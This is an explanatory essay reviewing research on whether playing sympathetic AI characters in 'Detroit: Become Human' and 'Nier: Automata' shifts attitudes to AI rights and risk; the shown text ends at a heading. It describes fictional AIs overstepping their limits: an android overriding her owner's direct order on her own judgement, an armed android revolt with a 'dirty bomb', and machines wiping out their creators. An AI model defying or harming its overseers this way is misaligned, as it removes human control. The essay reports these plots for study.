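# Does playing as a sympathetic AI change what people think about AI rights and AI danger?

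## What do these games ask of the player, and what would count as a change of mind?

Some video games cast the player as an artificial intelligence (AI) that has feelings, makes choices and asks to be treated like a person. The two best known are *Detroit: Become Human*, which Quantic Dream released in 2018, and *Nier: Automata*, which PlatinumGames developed and Square Enix published in 2017. By early 2026 *Detroit* had sold 15 million copies and *Nier* more than 10 million. Few researchers have tested whether spending hours playing as a fictional machine changes what people believe about real ones.

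One scene from *Detroit* shows why anyone would expect playing as an AI to change a person's views. The game is set in 2038, in a city where androids (robots that look almost exactly human) do the housework, mind the children and fill many other jobs. Kara is an android housekeeper whose owner is violent towards Alice, the young girl of the house. One night he orders Kara not to move and goes after Alice. A wall appears in front of Kara. Schubert's *Liberty for Androids!* describes how the player pushes against this wall with a combination of buttons until it shatters. Kara is now a "deviant", the game's word for an android that has stopped obeying, and she can go to Alice.

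The scene leaves little doubt about who is right, because the only human adult in the house is the danger and the child would suffer badly if Kara obeyed. But the same events can also be described as an AI system overriding a direct human instruction on its own judgement. That is more or less what worries people concerned about AI risk, the chance that AI systems cause severe harm, up to loss of human control or human extinction. Kara's scene has a *personhood framing*, meaning that its main question is whether the machine is a person and deserves rights. In a *risk framing*, the main question would be what a capable machine might do to people.

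### The two games

Besides Kara, the player of *Detroit* controls Connor, a police android who hunts deviants, and Markus, a carer who later leads an android uprising. Their stories branch according to the player's choices. The opening mission, in which Connor negotiates with an android that has taken a girl hostage, has six endings. After each chapter, a flowchart shows the paths the player took and missed, along with the percentage of other players who chose each one. Connor can join the uprising or try to stop it, and Markus can lead a peaceful march or an armed revolt. Certain earlier choices also give Markus access to a "dirty bomb".

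*Detroit* includes dangerous-machine material, but its design favours the androids. A gauge of public opinion runs from "hated" to "supportive" and climbs when the androids behave peacefully. Schubert argues that players will treat it as a score to push up. Sad music accompanies a failed uprising, and both the peaceful and the violent route can lead to a happy ending in which the androids win a place of their own. Bubnowska (2025), in *How decisive are you while playing a video game?*, likewise finds that the design fosters empathy for the androids while it steers players towards set outcomes. This is useful to an experimenter because everyone who finishes *Detroit* has been encouraged at length to sympathise with the androids. The drawback is that players have not all seen the same story.

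*Nier: Automata* starts by presenting machines as enemies. In the year 11945, androids are fighting for a humanity that has supposedly fled to the moon, against "machine life-forms" built by alien invaders. The player first controls 2B, a combat android, and destroys machines by the hundred. Gmeinbauer and Polak-Rottmann (2021), in *Of Dying Machines and Grievable Digital Lives*, describe how the early dialogue presents these enemies as having no inner life. 2B's partner, the android 9S, insists that they have no heart and only imitate human language.

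Then the story ends, and the player goes through the same events again as 9S. This second run opens with a short episode in which the player controls one of the enemy machines, which clumsily pours oil over the broken body of its brother. 9S can also hack into machines, and through him the player now overhears their thoughts. Boss enemies whose names were unreadable in the first run turn out to be named after philosophers. The fights are the same, but the player now knows more about the enemies.

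In *Nier*'s backstory, the machines long ago wiped out the aliens who made them, which would suit a risk framing very well. This comes up only briefly in the script, and the player spends the following hours considering whether a machine's death deserves grief.

Philosophers would say that both games are about *moral status*. A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, so that it can be wronged. Playing the games can't change a real chatbot's moral status, but it might change *moral consideration*, which is how much people actually treat a being's interests as mattering. Surveys and experiments measure moral consideration.

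It also matters whether the player controls the AI or accompanies it. In *Nier*, 9S fights beside the player in the first run, and the player controls him in the second. Playing *as* an AI means seeing what it sees and making its decisions. Playing *alongside* one is closer to having a robot colleague, whose decisions the player can only observe. *Of Cyborgs and Cats* (Smith, 2024) examines nonhuman avatars and nonhuman companions in *Nier* and in *Stray*, a game whose hero is a cat in a city of robots. Someone who watches a recording of Kara's scene does neither, and never has to press the buttons that break the wall.

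Real audiences mix playing and watching. In an online survey of 268 *Detroit* players, Lagrange (2023), in *Individualized Communal Experience*, found that 36% had also watched someone else's playthrough online and 31% had played while friends looked on. If these players come to feel differently about androids, the survey can't show whether controlling the character contributed to the change.

### Four beliefs that can move separately

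A player who says a game changed their view of AI could be referring to any of four beliefs: that machines could be conscious, that machines deserve rights, that the player would accept a machine in daily life, or that machines are dangerous. Surveys in the United States show that these beliefs are only loosely related.

Polls about AI consciousness usually ask about *sentience*, the capacity to have experiences such as pain or pleasure. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that among 1,099 American adults surveyed in late 2024, 17% believed that sentient AIs already exist and 35% believed that they are possible, while 40% were unsure whether they are possible. If a story set in 2038 bears on either belief, it bears on whether sentient AIs are possible. A player could become far more open to the idea of conscious machines in the future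 and still be certain that no current chatbot feels anything.

Questions about AI rights tend to be conditional on the AI being sentient. In the newest wave of the same survey series, Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), 64% of Americans agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 51% supported welfare standards for them. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found lower support for giving sentient AIs legal rights, at 38% in 2023. A respondent can say yes to all these questions and still think that no existing AI is sentient.

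Acceptance is different again, as *Detroit* illustrates. Its citizens let androids cook their meals and raise their children, but make them stand at the back of the bus. A person can want a robot in the house precisely because it will do as it is told; 85% of the Sentience Institute's respondents wanted AI to be subservient to humans. Players of *Detroit* who grow fonder of the idea of an android nanny have become more accepting of androids, but not necessarily more concerned for them.

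Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Neither game has much to do with that larger worry, because the machines in both act for their own reasons.

People can consistently believe that a sentient AI would deserve respect and that nobody should make one. A good number of respondents to the Sentience Institute's survey must hold both views, since 69% favoured a ban on creating sentient AI. The beliefs also change separately over time. Between 2021 and 2026, Americans became more worried about AI and the share who thought sentient AIs deserve respect fell by 11 points, but the share who believed some current AI is sentient barely changed, from 18% to 17%.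 A study that combined these beliefs into a single "attitude to AI" score could miss a real change or report one that never happened.

An emotional scene doesn't necessarily change a belief, either. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could earn more money by "harming" an AI. When they did, it described its suffering at length and pleaded with them to stop. This had little influence on whether they thought the AI was sentient, and most thought it was pretending. The paper acknowledges that more immersive conditions might have more effect. A long game with a sympathetic hero is about as immersive as fiction gets, so it is a natural place to look for such an effect. One complication is that the player knows from the start that Kara is fictional and that her feelings are real within the fiction.

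### What a convincing test would need

Imagine a study of 400 adults who have never played *Detroit*. The researchers ask each of them about AI, then randomly assign half to play Kara's chapters. The other half form the *control group*, which gets everything except the thing being tested. Afterwards, everyone answers the questions again.

The earlier answers let researchers measure how far each person's views moved. Without the control group, they might credit playing as Kara for a change that came from a pleasant afternoon or from seeing the same questions twice. Drawing lots to decide who goes in which group, called *random assignment*, keeps science-fiction fans from ending up mostly in one group. A follow-up some weeks later would show whether a change in opinion lasted or was only a passing mood.

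What the study can show depends on what the control group does. If they play a puzzle game, a difference between the groups could come from any feature of *Detroit*, including its music. If they play the same plot with a human housekeeper, the difference comes from Kara's being an android. If they watch a recording of Kara's chapters, it comes from playing. Li and van Berlo's *Video games for good* reports a laboratory experiment with 166 people on a related subject, stigma against victims of gendered violence. Taking the victim's perspective in a game increased players' sense of embodying the character, which in turn increased their empathy for such victims. A test of android heroes would look for a similar result. Unlike those victims, though, Kara has no obvious counterpart outside the game, so the questionnaire has to ask about real AI systems as well as fictional androids. Someone may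 agree that Kara deserves freedom without meaning anything about the software on their phone.

Once the answers are in, the researchers need to know how large the difference is. The usual *effect size*, Cohen's d, is

d = (average of the game group − average of the control group) / spread of scores,

where the spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a person's score from the average. Say the question is whether an AI's suffering would matter, on a scale from 1 to 7. The players average 4.6, the control group 4.0, and the spread is 1.2. Then d is 0.5, which by convention is a medium effect; 0.2 is small and 0.8 large. A medium effect is less dramatic than it sounds. Pick one player and one member of the control group at random, and (if scores follow the usual bell curve) the player will have the higher score about 64 times in 100. With no effect at all it would be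 50.

*Statistical significance* is another measure, based on how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this big if the game did nothing. Researchers by custom call a result significant when that would happen less than 5% of the time. A significant result isn't necessarily important, since even a trivial difference will be significant if the study has enough participants, and a study with too few will miss a worthwhile one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of 0.2, a study needs nearly 400 people in each group, so the imaginary experiment above, with 200 in each, would have only about an even chance of detecting it. The 5% rule also becomes misleading when researchers ask many questions. If the game has no influence on the answers to twenty questions, on average one will still show a significant difference.

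These demands are why fans' opinions, however sincere, prove little. People choose the games they play, a problem researchers call *self-selection*. Someone already inclined to pity robots is more likely to buy and finish a game about oppressed androids, and far more likely to be discussing it online years later. Lagrange's survey, for example, recruited largely through Reddit and Facebook forums devoted to *Detroit*, questioned people only after they had played, and had no control group. Participants rated their immersion at 6.49 out of 7, and 83% had replayed the game. David Cage, its director, says that a little over 50 to 60% of his studio's players replay even one branch. Lagrange openly acknowledges "a clear bias towards the fandom". The survey is informative about how devoted players experience *Detroit*, which was its purpose, but it leaves out players who got bored after an hour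 and thought the androids were silly.

Correlations in general surveys have the same weakness. Pauketat and colleagues found that people with more exposure to robot and AI material, including fiction, tended to show more moral concern for AI. But their participants from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit volunteers for studies, had seen more of this material than their nationally representative sample and showed *less* moral concern. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items, and demographic differences explained little of the gap in moral concern. Random assignment makes the comparison within a study fair but doesn't make the participants typical, so an effect found among online volunteers might be larger or smaller in the general public.

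## How could playing a character change what someone believes?

Psychologists can offer several explanations for why someone might think differently about androids after playing Kara's chapters in *Detroit*. In some, the change depends on controlling Kara, so a person who only watched the same scenes should change less or not at all. Others apply to any good story, so a film about an android housekeeper could have much the same effect as the game.

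### Becoming the character

*Identification* is a player's sense of sharing a character's goals, feelings and point of view. Klimmt, Hefner and Vorderer argue in *The video game experience as 'true' identification* that games produce an unusual form of it. In their theory, a player temporarily adopts some of the character's qualities as their own, while a film viewer relates to the hero as another person. *Cognitive Processes Involved in Video Game Identification* reports signs of this in an experiment with 60 men. Those who had played the shooter *Call of Duty 2* described themselves as less gentle and more soldier-like than a control group did.

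On this theory, someone who plays as Kara should come away feeling a little more like her, perhaps braver or more protective, and someone who watches should feel this less. But that is a change in how players see themselves. Their beliefs about androids would change only if they also concluded that, because Kara's fear felt like their own, machines like her could be afraid. The theory doesn't cover that inference, and the change it describes is temporary.

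The *Proteus effect* is people's tendency to act and think in line with the avatar they control (the figure that represents them on screen). Yee and Bailenson named it in 2007 after running two experiments in virtual environments. People with attractive avatars behaved more intimately towards the experimenters' accomplices than people with plainer ones, and people with tall avatars negotiated more confidently than people with short ones. *The proteus effect* (Yee, Bailenson and Ducheneaut, 2009) describes users as inferring from an avatar's appearance how they are expected to behave and think. The usual explanation is that people learn what they are like partly by observing themselves, much as an outsider would.

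If that is right, controlling Kara should change someone's beliefs more than watching her would. A rival explanation is that the avatar merely brings associated ideas to mind, and watching Kara for an hour would bring up the same ideas.

Either way, the effect pulls players towards whatever they already associate with the avatar, which may be negative. In a 2014 experiment by Yang and colleagues, people who played a violent game as a Black character had more negative attitudes towards Black people afterwards than those who played as a white character. A player who thinks of androids as cold and logical might play Kara that way.

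### Following the story and getting to know someone

*Absorption* in a story means giving it so much attention and feeling that you barely notice the room around you. Researchers also call this transportation, and *Video Games as Awareness Raisers, Attitude Changers, and Agents of Social Change* (2024) describes players as "travellers" who leave reality behind, form an emotional connection and return changed. Absorption may help a story persuade because people who are caught up in its events have little attention left for arguing with it. For example, a sceptic who would dispute an essay on android rights might not stop to argue while playing as the android Kara.

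People can also be absorbed in a story they only read or watch. Drawing on earlier work on storytelling, *Amplifying Player Experience to Facilitate Prosocial Outcomes in a Narrative‐Based Serious Game* (Wei, Schmierbach and colleagues, 2025) suggests that interactive stories could be more absorbing because the player helps to decide the plot. They could also be less absorbing, since a player looking for the right button isn't thinking about Alice. Absorption therefore gives playing an advantage over reading or watching only when the game is more absorbing.

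Another explanation builds on the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1954 proposal that prejudice falls when members of different groups meet, especially as equals and with a common goal to work towards. People can also get to know a character through a screen. This is *one-sided contact*, because the character never gets to know the viewer.

*A Path Out* (2025), a study of a game about a Syrian refugee, treats playing as a member of another group as a form of contact with that group. This seems questionable, because contact takes two parties and someone playing as Kara in *Detroit* isn't meeting her. The idea better fits someone watching *Detroit*, or someone on the first run of *Nier*, who plays alongside 9S. If contact is what changes beliefs, watching an android should be about as effective as playing one, and playing alongside one might be more effective than either.

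### Living with a choice

Responsibility is the explanation most distinctive to games. A viewer can think that Kara was right to break through the wall, but only the player can feel responsible for doing it. That feeling could shift a player's beliefs in more than one direction.

Players who chose to protect Alice might conclude that they care about an android's freedom. Players might also feel guilty, for instance when they learn what *Nier*'s machines were thinking. How guilty people feel seems to depend on the excuse they have. In *Testing Moral Disengagement and Proteus Effect Predictions on Feelings of Guilt*, Huang-Isherwood and Peña (2021) had 179 participants play a shooter as either a police officer or a gang member, and the results on guilt supported the idea that people feel less guilty about violence when they have a justification for it. Players have an excuse as Connor, because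 he is doing police work, and as 2B, for as long as they believe what 9S says about the machines.

Control could also make players less sympathetic than people who only watch. Players learn from games that results follow from decisions. Someone who has just steered a character out of trouble may decide that real people in similar trouble could do the same, and blame those who don't.

### A refugee's journey

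Researchers have tested some of this with games about human groups. The paper *A Path Out* reports an experiment with *Path Out*, an autobiographical game in which the player replays the young artist Abdullah Karam's escape from the Syrian civil war in 2014. Half of the 76 participants, recruited at a British university, played the first level, which took a little over half an hour on average. The other half spent about as long on *Metaphobia*, a murder mystery with similar mechanics and no political story.

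Afterwards everyone answered questions about Syrian refugees on a scale from 1 to 5. The refugee group averaged 4.17 and the control group 3.78 on questions about attitudes, such as whether refugees should have the same rights as British people (effect size 0.47). On questions about empathy, such as whether the participant could relate to a refugee's emotions, the averages were 3.24 and 2.91 (effect size 0.54). Both are medium effects.

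Questionnaires measure *explicit* attitudes, the ones people are willing to state. To measure *implicit* attitudes, the researchers used the implicit association test, a timed sorting task. If someone sorts faster when "refugee" shares a key with bad words than when it shares one with good words, their score suggests bias against refugees. The refugee group showed slightly less bias, but the difference (0.22) was small enough that it could be due to chance. Critics of the test argue that it may measure familiarity with a stereotype rather than agreement with it, so the result is hard to interpret in any case.

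The explicit result is encouraging but fragile. The published significance levels are one-tailed, meaning they count only chance differences in the predicted direction. On the stricter and more usual two-tailed test, the result for attitudes is barely significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of about 4%. Nobody measured the participants' views before they played. After half an hour of playing a Syrian refugee, participants could also easily guess the purpose of a questionnaire about Syrian refugees.

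It is also unclear which mechanism was responsible. The study is framed as a test of the Proteus effect, but it had no group that watched the game without playing it and no measure of how connected players felt to Karam. Some of the change may have been ordinary learning, since one empathy item measured whether participants understood why refugees need to seek asylum, which the game explains.

### Kara as a victim of violence

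Li and van Berlo's experiment on gendered violence used the game *Detroit*, and the victim, Kara, is an android. Participants played or watched the chapter in which she defies her owner and he then attacks her.

The participants were nearly all students, and most came to the laboratory in pairs. A coin toss decided who played and who sat beside the player and watched, in a darkened room and without talking. If a player left Kara standing still while the father climbed the stairs with his belt, the researcher reminded them that they were free to make their own choices. (This must have made the choice feel somewhat less free.)

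The players and the watchers did not differ significantly in *affective* empathy (feeling for someone) or *cognitive* empathy (understanding what they feel) for victims of gendered violence. The researchers had expected the players to end up with more empathy.

The study's positive finding, the indirect route through embodiment, rests on two numbers. Players' sense of embodying Kara exceeded the watchers' by 0.48 on the scale of the analysis. People who felt this more strongly also tended to have more cognitive empathy, by 0.25 for each unit of embodiment. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

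0.48 × 0.25 = 0.12.

However, with embodiment accounted for, playing was associated with *lower* cognitive empathy, by 0.32, a figure just short of significance. Combined with the gain associated with embodiment, this leaves the players slightly below the watchers, though the difference is well within the range of chance. Playing may have raised empathy through embodiment and lowered it in some other way, or it may have had no effect. The link between embodiment and empathy is also only a correlation. The experimenters assigned people to play or watch, but they didn't assign anyone to feel like Kara, and people who empathise easily may also find it easy to identify with a character.

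One result did favour the players. Their implicit bias against victims, which the researchers measured before and after, fell more than the watchers' did. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and whether people played or watched explained only 3% of the variation. Because everyone did one or the other, the study also can't show whether an hour playing or watching Kara has more effect than an hour doing something else.

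### The poverty game

In *Playing below the poverty line*, Roussos and Dovidio (2016) included the missing third group. They studied *SPENT*, a free online game that an advertising agency designed to promote empathy for the poor. The player is an unemployed single parent with $1,000 who has to get through 30 days. If the car breaks down, for instance, a player who pays for the repair may be evicted for unpaid rent, and one who takes the bus may be fired for being late.

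In their first study, 227 American adults recruited online either played *SPENT*, watched a recording of someone else playing it, or played a game about preparing a town for natural disasters. These are the averages, adjusted for age, gender, income and political views:

| Measure | Disaster game | Played *SPENT* | Watched *SPENT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern (1–5) | 2.48 | 2.98 | 3.49 |
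| Belief that the poor can control their poverty (1–6) | 3.21 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| Warmth towards the poor (1–50) | 32.40 | 34.34 | 36.43 |
| Support for anti-poverty policies (1–6) | 4.18 | 4.44 | 4.72 |

Watching *SPENT* made a significant difference on all four measures compared with playing the disaster game, in which people protected a town from floods. Playing *SPENT* raised only empathic concern. Its players did not differ significantly from the disaster game's players in warmth towards the poor, the attitude that *SPENT*'s makers most wanted to improve.

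Roussos and Dovidio blame players' sense of control. They argue that players who feel in charge of what happens in the game come to think poor people in general have similar control, and so are responsible for their own poverty. Players did feel more in charge than watchers did, but the first study doesn't support the rest of the argument. Its players believed slightly less than the control group that poverty is controllable. Players who made it to the end of the month should have been the most inclined to think that anyone can, yet they showed marginally more empathic concern and more support for anti-poverty programmes.

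The second study, with 47 undergraduates, gives the argument some support. Playing *SPENT* again had no overall effect on attitudes, this time compared with playing a game about recycling. But students who already doubted that society rewards merit felt colder towards the poor after *SPENT* than similar students did after the recycling game, and were more likely to think that the poor had made bad choices. The game was meant to produce sympathy, but it apparently reduced sympathy among the students most disposed to feel it. With only about two dozen students in each group, the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

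### Is control the active ingredient?

The poverty studies suggest that controlling a character isn't enough to change someone's mind, because people who played *SPENT* changed their views less than people who watched it.

These results don't prove that control is useless or harmful, however. In the first study, players scored between the other two groups on every measure. Their gain in warmth, divided by the overall spread of scores, gives an effect size of about 0.2, compared with roughly 0.4 for watchers. A study of that size would usually miss an effect of 0.2. Roussos and Dovidio don't report a direct test of whether watchers felt warmer towards the poor than players did. They do report one for empathic concern, where the watchers' lead fell just short of significance. They also excluded everyone who had watched one of the four recordings, because it was shorter and had produced less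 empathy and liking. That may have been reasonable, but it can only have made watching look more effective.

Wei and colleagues took a more direct approach by varying how much control players had in a short role-playing game about school bullying. They ran two studies, with 130 and then 250 American students. All players could walk around the school, but only some could choose what their character said. For the rest, the program picked lines at random. In both studies, having the choice made players feel more autonomous, and those who felt more autonomous identified more with their character. This is fair evidence that control makes people identify more with the character they play.

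The evidence for the later steps is weaker. In the first study, neither engagement with the story nor empathy predicted whether players intended to help bullied students. In the second, the full chain from control to engagement to empathy to the intention to help appeared only among those who had played the bully. The links after the first are again correlations, and the researchers' overall model fitted the data poorly. Still, the result suggests that playing someone who does harm may turn a player's sympathy towards the victims. If so, in a game like *Nier*, the first hours of killing machines as 2B could matter more than anything the player learns by being an android.

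Making moral choices also does not necessarily increase empathy. In *Empathy in action* (2026), 64 adults made moral decisions while helping a distressed boy look for his lost dog in virtual reality. Their altruistic attitudes rose, but their self-reported empathy fell. The study had no control group, so it cannot show why, but measuring only one of the two would have missed that they moved in opposite directions.

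These experiments suggest that controlling a character changes a player's relationship with that character more reliably than it changes their opinion of the character's group. Šosvald and Kolek, who design such games, acknowledge in *Investigating the Role of Adaptivity in Video Games for Attitude Change* that the mechanism remains unclear. It might be the experience of playing, a particular game mechanic, or some combination.

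### How large are the effects, and do they last?

*Video Games and Attitude Change* (Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues, 2023) is a *meta-analysis* of experiments on games and attitudes, which means it pools the results of many studies to estimate an average. The average effect was 0.24 on explicit attitudes (101 results) and 0.36 on implicit attitudes (18 results), measured in Hedges' g, which can be read like Cohen's d. An effect of 0.24 means that a random player would have a more favourable attitude than a random non-player about 57 times in 100.

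The results behind the average vary a good deal. In *Gendered violence and sexualized representations in video games*, Cross, Kaye and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with 200 people in total, varying the enemies' gender and the characters' clothing and agency. They reported no effect on attitudes to gender. Kolek and colleagues judged half the studies in their analysis to be at high risk of bias, but they found little sign that researchers had withheld disappointing results, which is a common reason to distrust such averages.

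With 76 participants, as in the refugee study, an observed effect has to reach nearly 0.4 to count as significant, even on the lenient test. If the true effect of *Path Out* is the average of 0.24, a study that small could get a significant result only by overestimating it. The "failed" poverty game had an effect of about 0.2, which is close to that average.

Most of these researchers questioned people right after play, when an effect should be largest. In one Czech experiment, researchers also tested participants later. The participants played *Czechoslovakia 38-89: Borderlands*, a game about the expulsion of the Sudeten Germans after the Second World War, and came to judge the expulsion more harshly than a control group did. On specific questions about the expulsion, the effect was 0.53 at first and still 0.44 at the later test. On general questions, it fell from 0.34 to 0.16 and was no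 longer significant.

If *Detroit* works in a similar way, its most lasting effect might be *domain-specific*, meaning limited to the themes the game showed. Players might still feel warmer towards androids that look after children long after any general sympathy for machines had faded.

### From refugees to machines

Everyone who played *Path Out* already knew that refugees have feelings. The game could make those feelings more vivid, or lead players to give them more weight, but it didn't have to establish that they exist. Whether machines have feelings is the main thing in dispute. People can be asked whether they relate to a Syrian refugee's emotions whatever they think of asylum policy, but if they are asked the same question about a chatbot, many will reply that it has no emotions to relate to.

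*Path Out* is also a kind of testimony. Karam really made the journey, so a player who learns what it was like learns about a real event. Kara's feelings are invented, and a player can't learn from them whether a machine outside the game could have any. Šosvald and Kolek point out that people tend to give less credence to information that contradicts what they already believe. Anyone who is sure that machines can't feel can discount *Detroit* unusually easily, because it is fiction.

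A lack of similarity between player and character may be another obstacle. In the first *SPENT* study, participants who were below the poverty line did become warmer towards the poor after playing, by about 7 points out of 50, while better-off players hardly changed. Wei and colleagues also found that players identified more with an avatar when they saw it as similar to themselves. No player of *Detroit* is an android, so the game makes its androids more relatable by giving them human faces, voices and troubles. But players may then sympathise with the humans the androids resemble. Li and van Berlo could use Kara to study attitudes towards abused women, without asking participants about androids, because she is so easy to see as an abused woman.

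Some of the differences could work in the machines' favour. The backlash that Roussos and Dovidio describe depends on blame, and they expect it to be much weaker for groups that nobody blames for their own misfortune. Few people would blame an android for being built as a servant. A player's sense of control might even help here, by encouraging the belief that androids make real choices. But a machine that makes its own choices is both a better candidate for moral consideration and more worrying to live with, and the experiments on human groups don't show which of these conclusions a player would draw. The refugee questionnaire asked about rights, work, laziness and marriage, but not about danger.

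## How do players treat the androids, and what do they say about them?

The worldwide percentages in *Detroit*'s flowcharts show how a great many players treated the androids, which adds to what a few players say about them. The percentages are there to entertain, though, so they need careful handling as evidence.

### Counting choices

Holl (2019) explains in *Rise of the machines* that collecting the percentages for every branch is slow, because someone has to play every possible outcome at least once to see them. The game has 32 chapters with three or more endings each, and some scenes open only to a player who made the right choice many chapters earlier. Holl planned for three trained coders to identify the moral decisions afterwards. For each, they would note the value at stake (such as care, fairness or respect for authority), whether the characters affected were humans or androids,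 and whether the player had limited time to decide.

*Moral Minds in Gaming* (Holl and Melzer, 2022) classed 73.21% of the game's decisions as morally relevant, a large share of which concerned harm or authority. Players tended to choose the moral option, and did so more often when time was short or when nonhuman characters were involved.

Players lean moderately towards the moral options. Moini (2024), in *Morality, AI, and Humanity in Detroit*, cites the study for a figure of 62.24% in favour of the moral option, with good and bad options about equally common. The figure makes more sense as an average across decisions than as a proportion of players, which is how Moini treats it, because worldwide totals don't follow individuals from one choice to the next. If 62% of players chose the moral option in each of 20 decisions, the same 62% might have been kind every time and the rest cruel every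 time, or every player might have been kind in about 12 of the 20.

The most relevant result here is the one about nonhuman characters, which appears to show that players treat androids better than people, but it compares different scenes, and the game's writers decided what happens in each. Most of *Detroit*'s androids are victims, while its humans include Todd, Kara's violent owner. A player could be more willing to spare a frightened android than a man holding a belt without caring which of them is human. To isolate the difference, researchers would need to test the same scene twice, once with an android in the role and once with a human.

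Players can make the same "good" choice for different reasons. Someone who has Kara break through the wall may approve of androids disobeying, or may just want Alice to be safe. A total of players' choices doesn't distinguish between these two players, although they might give opposite answers when asked whether real AI systems should ever override an instruction.

Holl acknowledges other gaps in the data. The percentages probably cover a huge number of players, since 1.5 million people had spent 20 million hours in the game ten weeks after release, about 13 hours each. But nobody outside the companies involved knows exactly how many players are included or how people who play a chapter twice are counted. The percentages also don't show players' motives, and a game like *Detroit* may attract a particular kind of player.

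Early in *Detroit*, Connor arrives at the hostage scene, where he can find an exotic fish floundering on the floor beside its broken aquarium and choose whether to save it. By August 2018, 64% of players had put it back in the water, 6% had looked at it and left it there, and the other 30% had never examined it. About nine in ten of those who looked at the fish saved it. Before release, more than 2,400 visitors to two games conventions tried a demo of the chapter, and most of them saved the fish, according to a studio announcement reported by PlayStation LifeStyle (2017). Players are also kind to the androids, but as with the fish, this kindness alone doesn't show that the game changed their views.

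### A laboratory version

The *Kill or Spare* experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers knew who was playing. They had 101 people play four chapters of *Detroit* for about 55 minutes, making up to 13 moral decisions. Some participants first received a description of their character as moral, others received one of the character as immoral, and the rest received neither. The researchers also varied whether players had to decide under time pressure.

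Players mostly behaved morally whichever description they had received. Time pressure made moral choices more common, as it had in the worldwide totals.

Both results make it harder to read kindness in the game as a sign of changed beliefs. The theory of identification suggests that players readily take on their character's qualities, but the people with an "immoral" character didn't behave noticeably worse. They seem to have kept to their own standards, although a short description is a much weaker influence than several hours of playing as Kara. And someone with a few seconds to choose is doing what feels decent, not working out whether androids have moral status. It may feel decent because the android on the screen looks and sounds like a frightened person.

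### The second time round

Replays turn out to matter a good deal. Lagrange's survey of *Detroit* fans asked about three major choices. In one, Kara has to accept who Alice really is (she turns out to be an android too) and can stay close to her or become distant. In another, Markus leads the uprising peacefully or violently. In the third, Connor can shoot a defenceless android called Chloe, in a scene that tests whether he has developed empathy. Leaving out people who couldn't remember, the answers come to this:

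| Choice | First playthrough | Replayers who chose differently the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Kara stays close to Alice | 97% | 71% |
| Markus stays peaceful | 84% | 26% |
| Connor refuses to shoot Chloe | 88% | 44% |

The first column looks like strong sympathy for androids, since nearly everyone stayed close to Alice after learning she was an android. The second column looks less sympathetic. Among the replayers, 92 changed their choice about Chloe, but only 28 had shot her the first time. So at least 64 people, about three in ten of those who could remember both choices, must have spared her the first time and shot her when they replayed.

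It seems unlikely that these players had turned against androids in the meantime. From the reasons for replaying that Lagrange listed, 71% chose discovering the parts of the flowchart they had missed, the most popular answer, and 40% wanted to see what happened if one or more of their characters died. Lagrange also suggests that players found it easier to change Kara's behaviour because they empathised with her less. A simpler explanation is that almost everybody had stayed close to Alice the first time, so they had not yet explored the unkind branch.

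Players evidently treat the androids sometimes as people and sometimes as parts of a story they want to see. If the worldwide percentages include second playthroughs, they combine both kinds of behaviour. The overall lean towards moral choices might then understate how kindly people behave the first time, when they don't yet know the outcome and probably care about it most.

### Letting Chloe go

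The android in Connor's scene has the same name and face as Chloe, the hostess who appears on the main menu whenever someone starts *Detroit*. This Chloe becomes more familiar over the weeks. In Quantic Dream's *How Chloe Became Human* (2021), David Cage says the team used the console's clock so that she could greet players on New Year's Eve or react to how long they had been away. She also comments on what they have done in the story. Cage says the result "emulates some form of 'consciousness'", and that the team achieved it simply by giving the script more entry points, depending on conditions and variables.

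After the first playthrough, Chloe asks the player to set her free. If the player agrees, she leaves and the menu stays empty. If the player refuses, she stays, but her memory is erased.

Cage says "a large majority" let her go, but gives no percentage. He takes the result as proof that the studio had made players care about her. It probably had, but the scene comes at the end of a long story about freeing androids, which has prepared players to see refusing as the wrong choice.

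Chloe's request is still more interesting than most of the choices in the flowcharts, because it treats the player as a human who owns an android. Everywhere else in *Detroit*, the player acts as an android, deciding what Kara or Connor should do. Letting Chloe go also means a small loss outside the story, since she no longer keeps the player company on the menu.

Many players complained that Chloe was gone for good after they freed her. Guillaume de Fondaumière, the studio's co-chief executive, asked on Twitter whether those players would like a new one. Siegler, in *Detroit: Become Human Retcons Secret Ending Involving Chloe*, reports that the answer was overwhelmingly yes. The studio then announced a patch that would let players get another Chloe while the original stayed free.

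The critic Gavia Baker-Whitelaw thought these players had missed the point. Writing in the Daily Dot, Baker-Whitelaw described the patch as a way to keep a slave and still enjoy the moral satisfaction of having freed one, and compared Chloe, an obedient assistant who looks like a young woman, to female-voiced products such as Alexa and Siri. On this reading, players had learned to make the right gesture at the end of the story without understanding why.

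Calling these players hypocrites may be too harsh, since nobody knows how many of the people who voted had also freed Chloe. Anyone could answer the Twitter poll, and those who missed her most had the most reason to. Even someone who did both needn't be a hypocrite. They may have wanted a happy ending for a character they liked, and later wanted a character on the menu screen again.

But if asking for a new Chloe was only a preference about a menu, the same reasoning applies to freeing the first one, which may have been only a preference about an ending. Both choices came from people deciding what they wanted from a game, so it would be odd to count the generous one as a moral judgement about machines and dismiss the selfish one as consumer behaviour.

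### A sacrifice for a stranger

In *Nier: Automata*, players can give up something much more valuable, their saved game. In the last of the main endings, the closing credits turn into a shooting game that is extremely hard to win alone. After enough failures, the player can accept help from a ring of ships representing other players, each of whom gave up their saved game so that someone else could finish. Players who get through can then delete their own save, often dozens of hours of progress, to help a stranger.

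Players who agree give up about as much as anyone can in a single-player game. A high rate of agreement would be impressive, but it would be evidence of generosity between people, because the request comes from a machine (one of the small support robots that accompany the androids) but the one who benefits is another human player. Players also reach the decision only after several runs through the game, so those who face it are probably among its greatest admirers.

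The ending could still affect how someone feels about machines, because players spend the whole sequence trying to save androids the story had condemned. To find out, a researcher would have to ask players directly about machines, ideally before the first run and again after the second, rather than only count deleted saves.

### Chloe's questionnaire

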